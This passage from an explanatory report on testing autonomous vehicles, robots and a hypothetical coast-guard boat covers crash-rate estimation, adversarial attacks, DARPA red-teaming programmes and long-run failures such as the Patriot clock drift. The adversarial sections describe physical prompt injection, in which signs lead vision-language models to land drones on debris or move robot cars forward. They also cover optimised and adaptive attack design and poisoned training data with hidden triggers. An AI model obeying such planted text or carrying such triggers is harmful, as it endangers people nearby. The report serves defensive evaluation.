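The result for the two-lane highway is well supported. The team ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and found a crash rate of about one in 6.3 million, which agreed with the weighted estimate. In the trained traffic, the car crashed about once in 312 tests, or 20,000 times as often. The number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. These counts leave out the training, which used 500 processor cores, but the same trained traffic worked on a second driving system without adjustment.

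The track figures need more caution. The real car drove among virtual vehicles, and the team simplified the traffic model because even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group. The ratios of 160,000 and 180,000 therefore compare two ways of testing in simplified traffic. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the estimated crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them. In all the experiments, the team mainly varied the other vehicles and the road layout, and left weather for later work.

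Feng and colleagues also found that a common way of training the network, in which it learns from the traffic it is currently generating, produced estimates of the crash rate that were too low. If the network misses a manoeuvre that leads to crashes, it generates no examples of that manoeuvre and cannot learn about it. The team could detect the error by comparing the result with 234 million ordinary tests, but a developer who uses the method to avoid running those tests could not make that comparison.

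### Scenarios from generative models

Since then, researchers have increasingly created dangerous scenarios with generative models, which produce new examples resembling their training data. Writing scenarios by hand is too slow to produce large numbers of them, and *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that searches for a crash often make other drivers behave unrealistically. The paper's model learns from simulated and real data to turn ordinary traffic scenes into dangerous ones. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts the dangerous vehicle to moves that a model of normal driving rates as fairly likely.

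Language models let testers start from a written description. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), a language model plays out a scenario, and then a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a realistic result, regenerates the vehicles' movements. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate the description into signal temporal logic. After the translation is checked automatically, another program changes generated traffic as little as possible to satisfy the specification, and a monitor rejects scenarios that don't comply. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent.

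This makes it much easier to turn an accident report or an engineer's worry into a test, but it leaves five of the 16 types without a valid scenario. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) also warn, in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, that favouring some scenarios in testing can mislead. A car that fails 30 of 1,000 generated scenarios does not therefore have a 3% failure rate on the road.

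Testers can stay closer to real traffic by selecting recorded scenarios. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) choose cases from a very large study of everyday driving so that the set represents ordinary conditions and also covers high-risk ones. But they can select only from what the study recorded.

### When the operational profile is wrong

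Testers can use the same simulated crash to find and fix a fault or to estimate how often such crashes will happen. Only the estimate depends on the operational profile, which supplies *p*(*x*) in the formula.

In the cut-in example, the testers assumed that dangerous cut-ins occur in one scenario in 10,000. If the real figure in their city is one in 1,000, the crash probability is ten in a million, and their estimate is ten times too low. More simulation will not correct this, because it only narrows the error range around the wrong number. Errors also multiply when a failure needs several conditions at once. If three independent conditions are each twice as common as the profile assumes, the failure is eight times as common as estimated.

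Profiles are least reliable for rare events, and recorded traffic contains few near-crashes. Yan, Zou and colleagues argue in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) that a simulator has to reproduce dangerous situations at the right frequencies, which they describe as a long-standing problem. A traffic model can simulate ordinary driving convincingly but badly misestimate how often drivers cut in with half a second to spare.

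The 100 simulated crashes are still useful because engineers can replay them, work out why the robotaxi braked too late and correct the fault without knowing how common cut-ins are. O'Kelly and colleagues likewise say their method can find dangerous scenarios efficiently even when its traffic model is inaccurate.

If the testers recorded the conditions in each run, they can also correct the estimate without rerunning the simulations. With the right figure for cut-ins, the weight of each crash rises from 0.0002 to 0.002 and the estimate rises to ten in a million. They can repeat the calculation for every profile they consider plausible and report the range. The correction may also change which fault they fix first. Another fault causing five crashes per million scenarios would look more urgent than the cut-in fault under the old profile, but less urgent under the new one.

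Reweighting cannot correct for a condition that the simulator never produces. If the coast guard's simulator has no fishing nets, its estimate assigns zero probability to a net fouling the propeller. An engineer can add a net and find out in an afternoon whether the boat steers into it, but will need records from the patrol area to estimate how often that will happen.

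## How are autonomous systems tested against deliberate attack?

In failure search, testers treat wind, traffic and sensor noise as random. But an attacker chooses the conditions, so testers can't weight a simulated crash by how often those conditions occur in ordinary use. Instead, they start with a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can access and wants.

The coast guard's boat might face two different kinds of attacker. A smuggler wants it to miss one vessel on one night, knows only what the manufacturer advertises, and owns a small radio jammer. A hostile navy wants to capture it, has an identical boat to take apart, and can spend months preparing. A boat that withstands the smuggler may still fail against the navy, so a test result means little unless the report describes the attacker.

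Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has the model's code and learned parameters, a black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs, and a gray-box attacker has something in between. An attacker with no access to the system can design an attack against a similar public model, and it may also work on the target. Secrecy gives limited protection to a product on sale. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker can buy or rent the same model of car and reverse-engineer it.

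### The main kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | What may limit the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Altered signs and surfaces | Puts a printed pattern on a sign, a road or a vehicle, so that software misses an object or detects one that isn't there | Tracking over several seconds, maps, other sensors |
| False lidar or radar returns | Sends light or radio pulses that a sensor mistakes for echoes | Comparison with cameras, checks for impossible movement |
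| Satellite-navigation jamming | Drowns the satellites' faint signals in radio noise | Motion sensors, radar, cameras |
| Satellite-navigation spoofing | Broadcasts imitation signals that give a false position | The same, if the system compares them with the satellite position |
| Misleading text | Places written instructions where a robot's camera will see them | Text filters, a separate controller that can veto unsafe actions |
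| Poisoned training data | Adds or alters examples so that a model learns a hidden fault | Control over data sources, inspection of the data |

Jamming is usually easy to notice because the receiver loses its position, but a spoofed receiver still reports a position, and following that false position may take the boat onto rocks. Testers need to stage both attacks. They generally send the signals through a cable, or transmit them in a shielded room or on an approved range, because broadcasting false signals elsewhere could mislead other ships and aircraft.

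Poisoning is hard to detect with ordinary testing. An attacker can train a model to behave normally unless a particular mark appears in the picture. Even an independent test set that developers have never seen will miss the fault if none of its pictures contain the mark.

Attackers can also combine these methods. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation for a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency, Bastian (2025) marks eight points of attack on a battlefield system, including the surroundings in which people collect training data, the sensors, the database, the model and the data feed in the field. Bastian said in an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on these risks had focused too heavily on the model alone.

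### From a fooled sensor to a crash

Fooling one component may have no effect on the vehicle. For an attack through a camera, the chance of a crash is

P(crash) = P(perception is fooled) × P(vehicle acts on the error) × P(crash follows)

where each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. Suppose a pattern fools a detector in 90% of attempts, tracking and maps correct 80% of the errors, and the car still stops in time in half of the remaining cases. The attack then causes a crash in 9% of attempts.

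*Dynamic Deception* (2026) distinguishes model-level evaluation, which tests the detector by itself, from system-level evaluation, which tests whether the car does the wrong thing. The results can differ completely. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not affect a full driving system.

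In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on cars that people can buy. They drove four popular cars, each a different model, past stop signs and 25 mph signs covered with patterns meant to make them undetectable. They reproduced three attacks, designed each against two public recognition models, and tried them on every sign type that each car could read. They ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times at 5 mph on the sunny roof of a car park.

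The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same model of car. Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three about 6% of the time.

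Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory explains much of the gap. In three of the four cars, the software remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, even when the testers then hid it for a minute. It forgot the sign only once the car had passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach. If the approach has *m* stretches in which the car could recognise a sign, and the attack works in each with independent probability *x*, then

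P(real sign stays hidden) = *x*ᵐ

P(false sign is accepted) = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding in each of five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign in 3% of approaches but gets a false sign accepted in 97%. Memory therefore makes the car harder to fool by hiding real signs but easier to fool with false ones. The team applied this reasoning to an attacker with full knowledge of the recognition model. One hiding attack had an average success rate of 56.8% across camera frames, but its success rate per approach was 6.6%.

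Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because every attack failed on the one car without it, and the car that missed the stop signs had it. The study also doesn't show any effect on driving, since it counted an attack as successful if the sign did not appear on the driver's display.

Chen and colleagues tracked the effects of attacks through to collision. They ran OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that owners can add to ordinary cars, in a closed-loop simulation, where each decision by the software changes what it encounters next. They altered the output of the perception software directly, without printing any patterns, by amounts taken from earlier attacks. These alterations made the car ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away, changed the curve that OpenPilot meant to follow by 3%, or did both. The researchers did 360 runs, repeating each combination of six scenarios, two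 starting distances and three kinds of attack ten times.

Without safeguards, all 360 attacked runs ended in a collision or a departure from the lane. Of the 120 runs with no attack, 12 ended that way, 10 of them when the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop. Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident caused by the false-distance attack when it had its own sensor, but only 19% when it relied on the same corrupted data as OpenPilot. It prevented about 40% of accidents caused by the steering attack, with or without its own sensor.

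Adding safeguards sometimes led to more accidents. When an attack corrupted both distance and steering, a simulated driver acting alone, with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, prevented 69% of accidents. Adding independent emergency braking and a check on the software's commands lowered this to 52%, mainly because the braking overrode the driver, which testing each safeguard separately would not have shown.

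The 100% accident rate applies only when the attack has already fooled the perception software. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that only some patterns fool it, and a real pattern on a real road would cause fewer accidents.

Test results also depend on how success is defined. In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch designed to cause collisions had a 100% success rate against four driving models on one recorded drive, but the largest rise in collision rate was from 16.7% to 33.3%. A patch of random texture also had a 100% success rate against one of the models, yet it left that model's collision rate unchanged. Judged by success rate alone, the two patches would have seemed equally dangerous to that model.

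Attackers may be able to mislead a car through data it accepts from other cars, without fooling its own sensors. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes simulations in which false data made a stopped vehicle in the car's lane appear to be outside it. The car braked late in four of ten runs, and in the worst case it was 0.1 seconds from a collision and could not stop safely. The researchers' own defence detected the false data in all 22 runs of this attack and a related one.

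### Robots that read signs

Some robots decide what to do using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Such a model may treat words in the robot's surroundings as instructions, a weakness known as prompt injection. A conventional stop-sign detector does not have this weakness because it does not interpret sentences.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can display a sign but cannot touch the robot or enter its network. The attacker knows the robot's task and general instructions and can send test images to the same language model. In a simulated city, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one strewn with debris. It chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but diverted to the debris-strewn roof in 92% of runs when a sign there said it was safe. The landing attack had succeeded on 66% to 73% of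 still images, depending on the model, so the later stages of the system do not seem to have weakened it.

The team also placed printed signs near a small robot car while another vehicle blocked its path. The signs raised the rate of wrong decisions to proceed from 4% to 88% with OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 17% to 54% with InternVL, an openly available model. One explanation from GPT-4o included the risk of a collision but gave the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The team appears to have scored these decisions on photographs from the robot's camera, so 88% is a rate of wrong commands. The collision rate might be lower if the robot had a separate sensor that could stop it.

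A larger experiment found lower success rates. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They photographed three table layouts with each of 20 misleading notes and one harmless note, then paired every photograph with three commands. Repeating these 189 combinations ten times for each model gave 5,670 trials, a total that overstates the variety of the tests. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. These are component-level results because the experiment did not move a robot arm.

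Judging from the models' written reasoning, an attack appears to succeed only if the model notices the note and then defers to it. A developer could make either less likely, but a robot that ignores all text could not read a warning label. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) inserts the attacker's text directly into the robot's list of observations, so the model does not have to notice it in the scene. Its success rates are therefore an upper bound, since a real camera would misread some of the text.

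*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested two NVIDIA driving models that explain their reasoning before choosing a path. The attacker corrupts typed or transcribed commands with spelling errors, odd capitals and scrambled words, without changing their meaning. In closed-loop simulation of 50 recorded clips, random corruption pushed the car significantly off course in up to 72% of cases. Changes in the explanation were only weakly related to changes in the path, so a runtime monitor that checked the explanation could miss a dangerous manoeuvre. Simple text filtering greatly reduced the effect of the corruption.

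GPT-4o dates from 2024, and neither of the sign studies covers the leading models of late 2026. A newer model may be better at rejecting irrelevant instructions, but it may also read small or distant text more reliably. Burbano and colleagues attribute their attack's greater success on GPT-4o partly to that model's better text recognition.

### Why an attack success rate is not a failure rate

Suppose an altered sign fools a robotaxi on 1% of passes. The chance that it succeeds at least once in *n* independent passes is

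P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If an attacker's sign has a 1% chance of fooling a robotaxi on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 300 passes is 95%. If robotaxis pass a junction 300 times a day, an attacker who leaves the sign there for one day will probably succeed at least once. The arithmetic is the same as in the zero-failure rule, but here repetition helps the attacker.

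If such a sign appeared by chance at one junction in ten million, it would add only one error per billion junctions to the fleet's ordinary failure rate. An attacker can instead put the sign at a busy junction beside a school on a foggy morning, when an error would also do more harm.

An average success rate can also hide how predictable an attack is. The average in the tests by Wang and colleagues was 6.7%, but all the misses came from one car model, which missed the stop sign every time under two of the attacks. An attacker who knew this would target that model. Similarly, the averages of Samarakoon and colleagues cover 20 notes, but an attacker needs only the best one. Testers should report the strongest attack as well as the average, then repeat it in fresh trials, because the best of 20 attacks in one experiment may have done best partly by luck.

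Testers cannot infer a maximum failure rate from a test in which every attack failed. Under the zero-failure rule, 300 unsuccessful attempts would suggest a success rate below 1%, but only for further attempts of the same kind. The next attacker may try something the team did not think of, and any successful attack can be repeated against every machine with the same software.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

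A defence can look strong because testers used only attacks designed before it existed. For example, if engineers slightly blur each image before the car's software analyses it, patterns that used to fool the software may stop working. But an attacker who knows about the blurring can apply it while designing new patterns and keep those that still work. An attack designed with the defence in mind is called an adaptive attack.

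Many attack algorithms estimate how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error, then change the pixels in the direction that increases the error. Some defences disrupt this calculation with randomness or abrupt steps without fixing the underlying errors. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Using attacks adapted to these defences, they defeated six completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks, which suggests that designers' own tests are not enough to show that a defence works.

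Burbano and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker put in more effort. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a sign with poorly chosen words succeeded 6% of the time, even after the team had optimised its appearance. Better words in plain black and white succeeded 26% of the time, and optimising both the wording and the appearance raised this to 73%. Testers who tried only the first kind of sign would have reported that the drone was fairly secure.

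Samarakoon and colleagues also tested defences. They warned the model to ignore text in the scene, asked it to check its plan against the original command, or masked the text. Each defence substantially reduced the attacks' success. But the team used the same 20 notes throughout, so the results do not show how well a defence would work against notes rewritten to get past it.

Developers can use a library of fixed, published attacks as a minimum test and repeat it after each update, because a system that fails against a published attack is vulnerable to anyone who can copy that attack. *MetAdv* (2025), a test platform for driving systems, includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and can run them in simulation or with a real vehicle connected to a virtual world.

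In a stronger test, the evaluator gives attackers a full description of the defence and a stated budget. The budget might limit their access to the model, the number of trial inputs, the size of the pattern, their hours of work and their money. The coast guard could then say, for example, that five specialists with the boat's software and a month of work found no way to make the boat leave its patrol area. This claim is limited, but a buyer can compare the specialists' resources with those of the attackers the boat is likely to face.

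Testers can also measure the time to compromise. Suppose ten teams each get 40 hours to attack the boat, and three succeed, after 6, 15 and 30 hours. The testers can report that 30% of teams succeeded within 40 hours, but they don't know how much longer the other seven would have needed. The measure also applies mainly to the first success, because a team that has found an attack may need only minutes to use it on a second boat.

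### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the model's answer, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. It replaces the search for attacks within that limit.

One common method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the model gives that answer with probability *p*, the answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

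*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. Testers estimate *p* from a finite number of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a stated level of confidence.

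This limit is small compared with the changes a physical attack can make. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A sticker that covers 1% of the image and changes the values there by half their range makes an alteration of size √(1,505 × 0.25), or 19.4, nearly 17 times the certified limit. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, who established this limit, reported certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, for alterations of size 0.5. For the other 51%, the model either gave a wrong answer or had no certificate for alterations of that size.

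Other methods certify that no patch up to a given size can change a model's answer. Burbano and colleagues suggest that this approach might also work against misleading signs. But an attacker can use a larger patch, and a certificate for a single image does not cover a vehicle's behavior over a whole journey. A certificate also does not show that the answer is correct, so a model can misread a sign without any attack and still have its answer certified.

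### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. It launched the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in response to defences that protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance (DARPA, 2019). GARD aimed to develop defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

Much of what GARD has released is testing tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory (a platform for repeatable evaluations), the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a dataset of physical patches, and a set of simple defences on which researchers can practise attacks. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office as the programme wound down. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.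 A senior DARPA official described the programme's defences as state of the art, but the budget documents called existing techniques brittle and partly blamed weak testing.

The second programme, SABER, tests whole battlefield systems. It pays for a red team, which plays the enemy and can combine physical changes, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare. In December 2024, the Department of Defense's manual told live-fire testers to include evasion and data poisoning, but in March 2025 Bastian's presentation stated that operational red-teaming of AI did not exist. DARPA's *SABER* adds that earlier attacks took place in much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown".

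DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a 24-month plan, with nine months of exercises on an uncrewed ground vehicle and then nine on a drone. In each nine-month period, the team will attack at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, in events lasting at least a week. The attackers will have different levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box". They will also test poisoned data. The programme excludes generative AI, so it will not test robots that run on language models.

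Bastian measures the red team's effectiveness with

*R* = 1/(*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

In this formula, *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights *θ* add up to one. With equal weights, a *T* of 0.4 and a *C* of 0.3, an attack that halves the ground vehicle's average speed scores 2.5, and one that cuts it to a quarter scores 3.2. The team aims for a 40% increase over its first score by the fourth experiment.

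Including time and cost improves on a bare success rate. But with a single score, a quick, weak attack can rate the same as a slow, devastating one, and the result depends on how DARPA sets the weights. The score could also rise because the team has become better at attacking, even if the vehicle hasn't changed.

SABER looks for weaknesses and does not fund defences, although the red team will share its findings with the system's developers. DARPA must approve any publication, and participants in the exercises need a secret-level clearance. As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results. Buyers outside the US military may therefore learn little from the programme, even if it works well.

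### Are attacks common enough to matter?

There is a reasonable case for giving deliberate attacks a low priority in civilian testing. Almost all known attempts to crash a vehicle with a specially designed pattern come from researchers. For a vandal, removing a stop sign is easier than designing a sticker for it, and would endanger human drivers too. Activists who wanted to stop robotaxis in San Francisco in 2023 put traffic cones on the bonnets. Waymo's serious crash rate over 271 million driverless miles, which include whatever interference its cars met, was far below the human benchmark. A developer with a limited budget might prevent more injuries by testing for heavy rain instead.

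The record shows how often people have attacked the cars so far, which could change once an attack becomes cheap or profitable. It provides little evidence of how the cars would respond to a capable attacker. In war, attackers already have the motive and the means. Jamming is routine in Ukraine, where both sides control some drones through fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed. SABER's drone exercise reflects the same problem, since developers are adding AI so that drones can finish a mission after losing contact with their operators.

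Interference with satellite navigation also affects civilians who are not its intended targets. In spring 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month because interference prevented its aircraft from using the airport's satellite-based approach. Ships in the Baltic, the Black Sea and the eastern Mediterranean have received false positions.

Jamming is part of the operational profile of a boat that patrols such waters. The coast guard can estimate how many hours a year it will last and include those hours when calculating the failure rate, as it would for fog. Attacks by a smuggler who studies this particular boat can't be estimated this way, because the number of attempts will depend partly on whether the first one works.

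## What goes wrong only after long operation, and how is it tested?

Some failures depend on how long a system has been running, how worn its parts are, or how much its surroundings have changed since testing. The coast guard's boat, for example, could fail on day 40 of a patrol, even in mild weather with no attacker nearby.

| What changes | Example on the patrol boat | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
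| Accumulated software state | Log files fill the disk, or a clock error grows | A restart, or deleting the files |
| Wear and lost calibration | Salt clouds a lens, or vibration turns a camera | Cleaning, repair, recalibration |
| The surroundings | A new wind farm stands where the chart shows open water | New charts or retrained models |
| What the system has learned | The boat learns to ignore weak radar echoes | Going back to an earlier version |
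| Supervisors' attention | Staff ashore dismiss alerts after weeks of false ones | Rest, rotation and practice |
| Exposure to rare shared events | A storm cuts off the control room that ten boats depend on | Nothing |

Rare shared events can cause failures in long deployments even if the system has not deteriorated. A storm may be as likely on day 5 as on day 50, but a longer deployment gives it more chances to occur.

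### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery guarding the nearby air base did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, explains that a small timekeeping error caused the failure.

The battery's computer counted the time since start-up in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count into seconds with only 24 bits of precision. One-tenth has no exact binary form, so the clock lost about 95 billionths of a second with every tick. The radar then processed only the echoes inside a window around the predicted position, and the clock error moved this window away from the missile:

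shift = *v* × *e* × *t*

Here *v* is the missile's speed, *e* is the clock error per hour (0.0034 seconds) and *t* is the number of hours since start-up. GAO's figures imply a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, so the window moved about 7 metres each hour.

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
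| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the shift was too large for a battery to track a Scud, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The designers had expected a Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place, against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour. In Saudi Arabia, it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles an hour. A thousand eight-hour tests would have shown no loss of tracking from this fault, but testers could have predicted the loss from just one of them by measuring the shift. Israeli forces attached data recorders to their batteries and found a shift of 20% after eight hours. At that rate, it would reach 50%, the limit for tracking, after 20 hours. US commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

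The US Army received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. According to GAO, officials corrected the software but did not work out how long a battery could safely run, because they assumed nobody ran one long enough to cause a failure. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack, and the Army later ran an endurance test to look for similar problems.

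### The Boeing 787's generator controllers

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to switch off all electrical power on their Boeing 787s at least once every 120 days (Federal Register, 2015). Boeing had found in its laboratory that each of the aircraft's four main generator control units contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. If all four units had started at the same time, they would enter this mode together and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, even in flight. The FAA warned that the crew could then lose control of the aircraft.

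The order does not give the size of the counter, but it probably ticked 100 times a second and reached 2³¹, a common limit for whole numbers in computers, after 248.6 days. The power-down took an estimated hour of labour, or $85 per aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the power-down with a requirement to install new software.

The Patriot's error grew steadily, so testers could have measured it within hours, but a 787 control unit might show no sign of trouble on day 247. Testers can find such a fault quickly by setting the counter just below its limit and letting it overflow, but they have to know the counter exists. For an autonomous system, this means listing every clock, counter and storage area in the software and testing each one near its limit.

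Having four units protects an aircraft when one fails independently, but not when all four run the same software, started at the same moment, and share a fault that appears after a fixed running time. If mechanics had started each unit on a different day, the failures would also have been on different days.

### Why many short runs cannot replace a long one

Reliability engineers often describe ageing with a power law. The expected number of failures in the first *t* hours of a run is

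*N*(*t*) = *at*ᵇ

where *a* sets the scale and *b* describes the pattern. If *b* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *b* is greater than 1, failures come faster as the run continues, and if it is less than 1, they become less frequent. Suppose testers carry out *m* runs of *T* hours, each from a fresh start. Compared with one run of *mT* hours, the expected number of failures is

*maT*ᵇ / *a*(*mT*)ᵇ = *m*¹⁻ᵇ

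The table compares 100 runs of 1,000 hours with a single run of 100,000 hours.

| *b* | Failures in the short runs, for each failure in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 |

Short runs overstate the long-run failure rate if most failures happen soon after start-up, and understate it if failures become more frequent with age. Suppose *b* is 3 and a machine would fail ten times in a run of 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, with repairs that restart it but don't reverse its ageing. The 100 short runs would produce an expected 0.001 failures, so the testers would almost certainly see none. They would then use the zero-failure rule to claim less than one failure per 33,000 hours, but by the end of the long run the machine would be failing about once every 3,300 hours.

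For the coast guard, 60 new boats that each spend one day at sea would have 1/3,600 as many failures as one boat on a 60-day patrol, if *b* is 3. What counts as a fresh start depends on the failure mechanism. If one boat makes a day trip on each of 60 days, and the crew ashore restarts its computer every morning but never cleans its hull, the trips will reveal weed on the hull but may miss a fault that builds up in the computer's memory.

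### Endurance and soak tests

An endurance test runs one system continuously or through its whole service life. In software, a soak test runs a program under realistic load for days or weeks while engineers record memory use, disk space, response times and clock errors.

These records matter as much as whether the system survives the trial. Suppose the boat's computer starts with 8 gigabytes of free memory, and a programming error uses up 6 megabytes an hour. At the end of the 14-day trial, the computer has lost 2 gigabytes and still works. On the first real patrol, it will run out of memory on day 56. A graph of free memory would show the trend within the first few days of the trial.

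Operators can also shorten the run instead of lengthening the test. If they restart the boat's computer every week, a two-week soak test covers twice the longest run the computer will have in service. The FAA's 120-day rule worked this way. But restarting has its own risks, because it leaves the boat without control for a minute or two, and it doesn't fix a worn bearing.

The coast guard can decide how many endurance tests are enough by counting whole missions. If the boat's chance of completing a mission were below 90%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be below 0.9ⁿ, which falls under 5% when *n* is 29. Ten boats could complete 29 patrols in three rounds, or about six months. The zero-failure rule gave a similar number, 28 missions, but relied on a constant failure rate within a mission. Counting missions avoids that assumption, though it does assume that every mission starts with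 a boat in the same condition.

Longer runs can reduce the number of boats needed. If *b* is 3, a run of two mission lengths counts as 2³, or eight, missions, so four boats at sea for 120 days each would be enough. But if *b* is 1, those four runs count as only eight missions in total and support a claim of 69% instead of 90%. Testers therefore need evidence of how the boat ages before they run fewer boats for longer.

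### Speeding up ageing

An accelerated life test uses harsher conditions than normal service to make parts age faster. Heat speeds up many chemical reactions, and engineers commonly calculate the effect with the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

*T*₁ and *T*₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the reaction responds to heat. If *E* is 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages 96 times as fast at 85°C as at 25°C, and 1,000 hours of testing represent 11 years. If *E* is really 0.5, the factor is 26 and the same test represents three years.

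The method applies only to the mechanism that the stress speeds up. Heat makes a seal harden sooner but does not make weed grow on the hull or a counter reach its limit. Too much heat can also melt a glue that would have lasted for decades in service. Testers can speed up some software faults by increasing the load, for example by feeding the boat's computer 60 days of radar contacts in one day. This would expose a memory leak that grows with each contact but not one that grows with each hour of operation.

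Testers can create sensor damage directly. They might fit a scratched or salt-covered lens, add noise to a lidar, or turn a camera slightly on its mount. A camera half a degree out of line misplaces a vessel 500 metres away by about 4.4 metres. The testers increase the damage in steps until the boat makes a dangerous mistake, which gives maintenance crews a limit they can use. If the boat operates safely with up to one degree of error and inspections show a drift of 0.1 degrees a month, the crew has at most ten months to realign the camera.

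Artificial ageing is only as realistic as the testers' assumptions about how sensors wear. In service, a lens may cloud while its mount loosens and its heater fails, and the combination may be worse than any one of these faults alone. Engineers can check these assumptions against worn sensors returned from real boats.

### Reliability-growth curves

A reliability-growth curve, like the one Butler and Finelli plotted, shows how reliability improves as engineers fix faults. The curve can follow the same power law as ageing, but here *t* is the total test hours across all machines and versions. If *b* is below 1, the system is improving.

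Suppose the boat's developer has recorded 20 failures after 1,000 hours of testing and 40 after 4,000. The failures doubled while the hours quadrupled, so *b* is 0.5. The current failure rate is *bN*/*t*, or one failure in 200 hours, which is better than the average of one in 100 over the whole programme. If the trend continues, the rate will fall to one failure in 1,000 hours after a total of 100,000 hours of testing.

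The Department of Defense's guidebook includes performance growth curves among its methods. They help a manager judge whether a programme is on course, but the forecast assumes that engineers will keep finding and fixing faults at the same pace. The curves also ignore how long each machine has been running. A developer could accumulate 100,000 hours in one-hour runs and produce an excellent curve without any evidence of how the system performs in its second hour of continuous operation.

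### Changing surroundings, learning and tired supervisors

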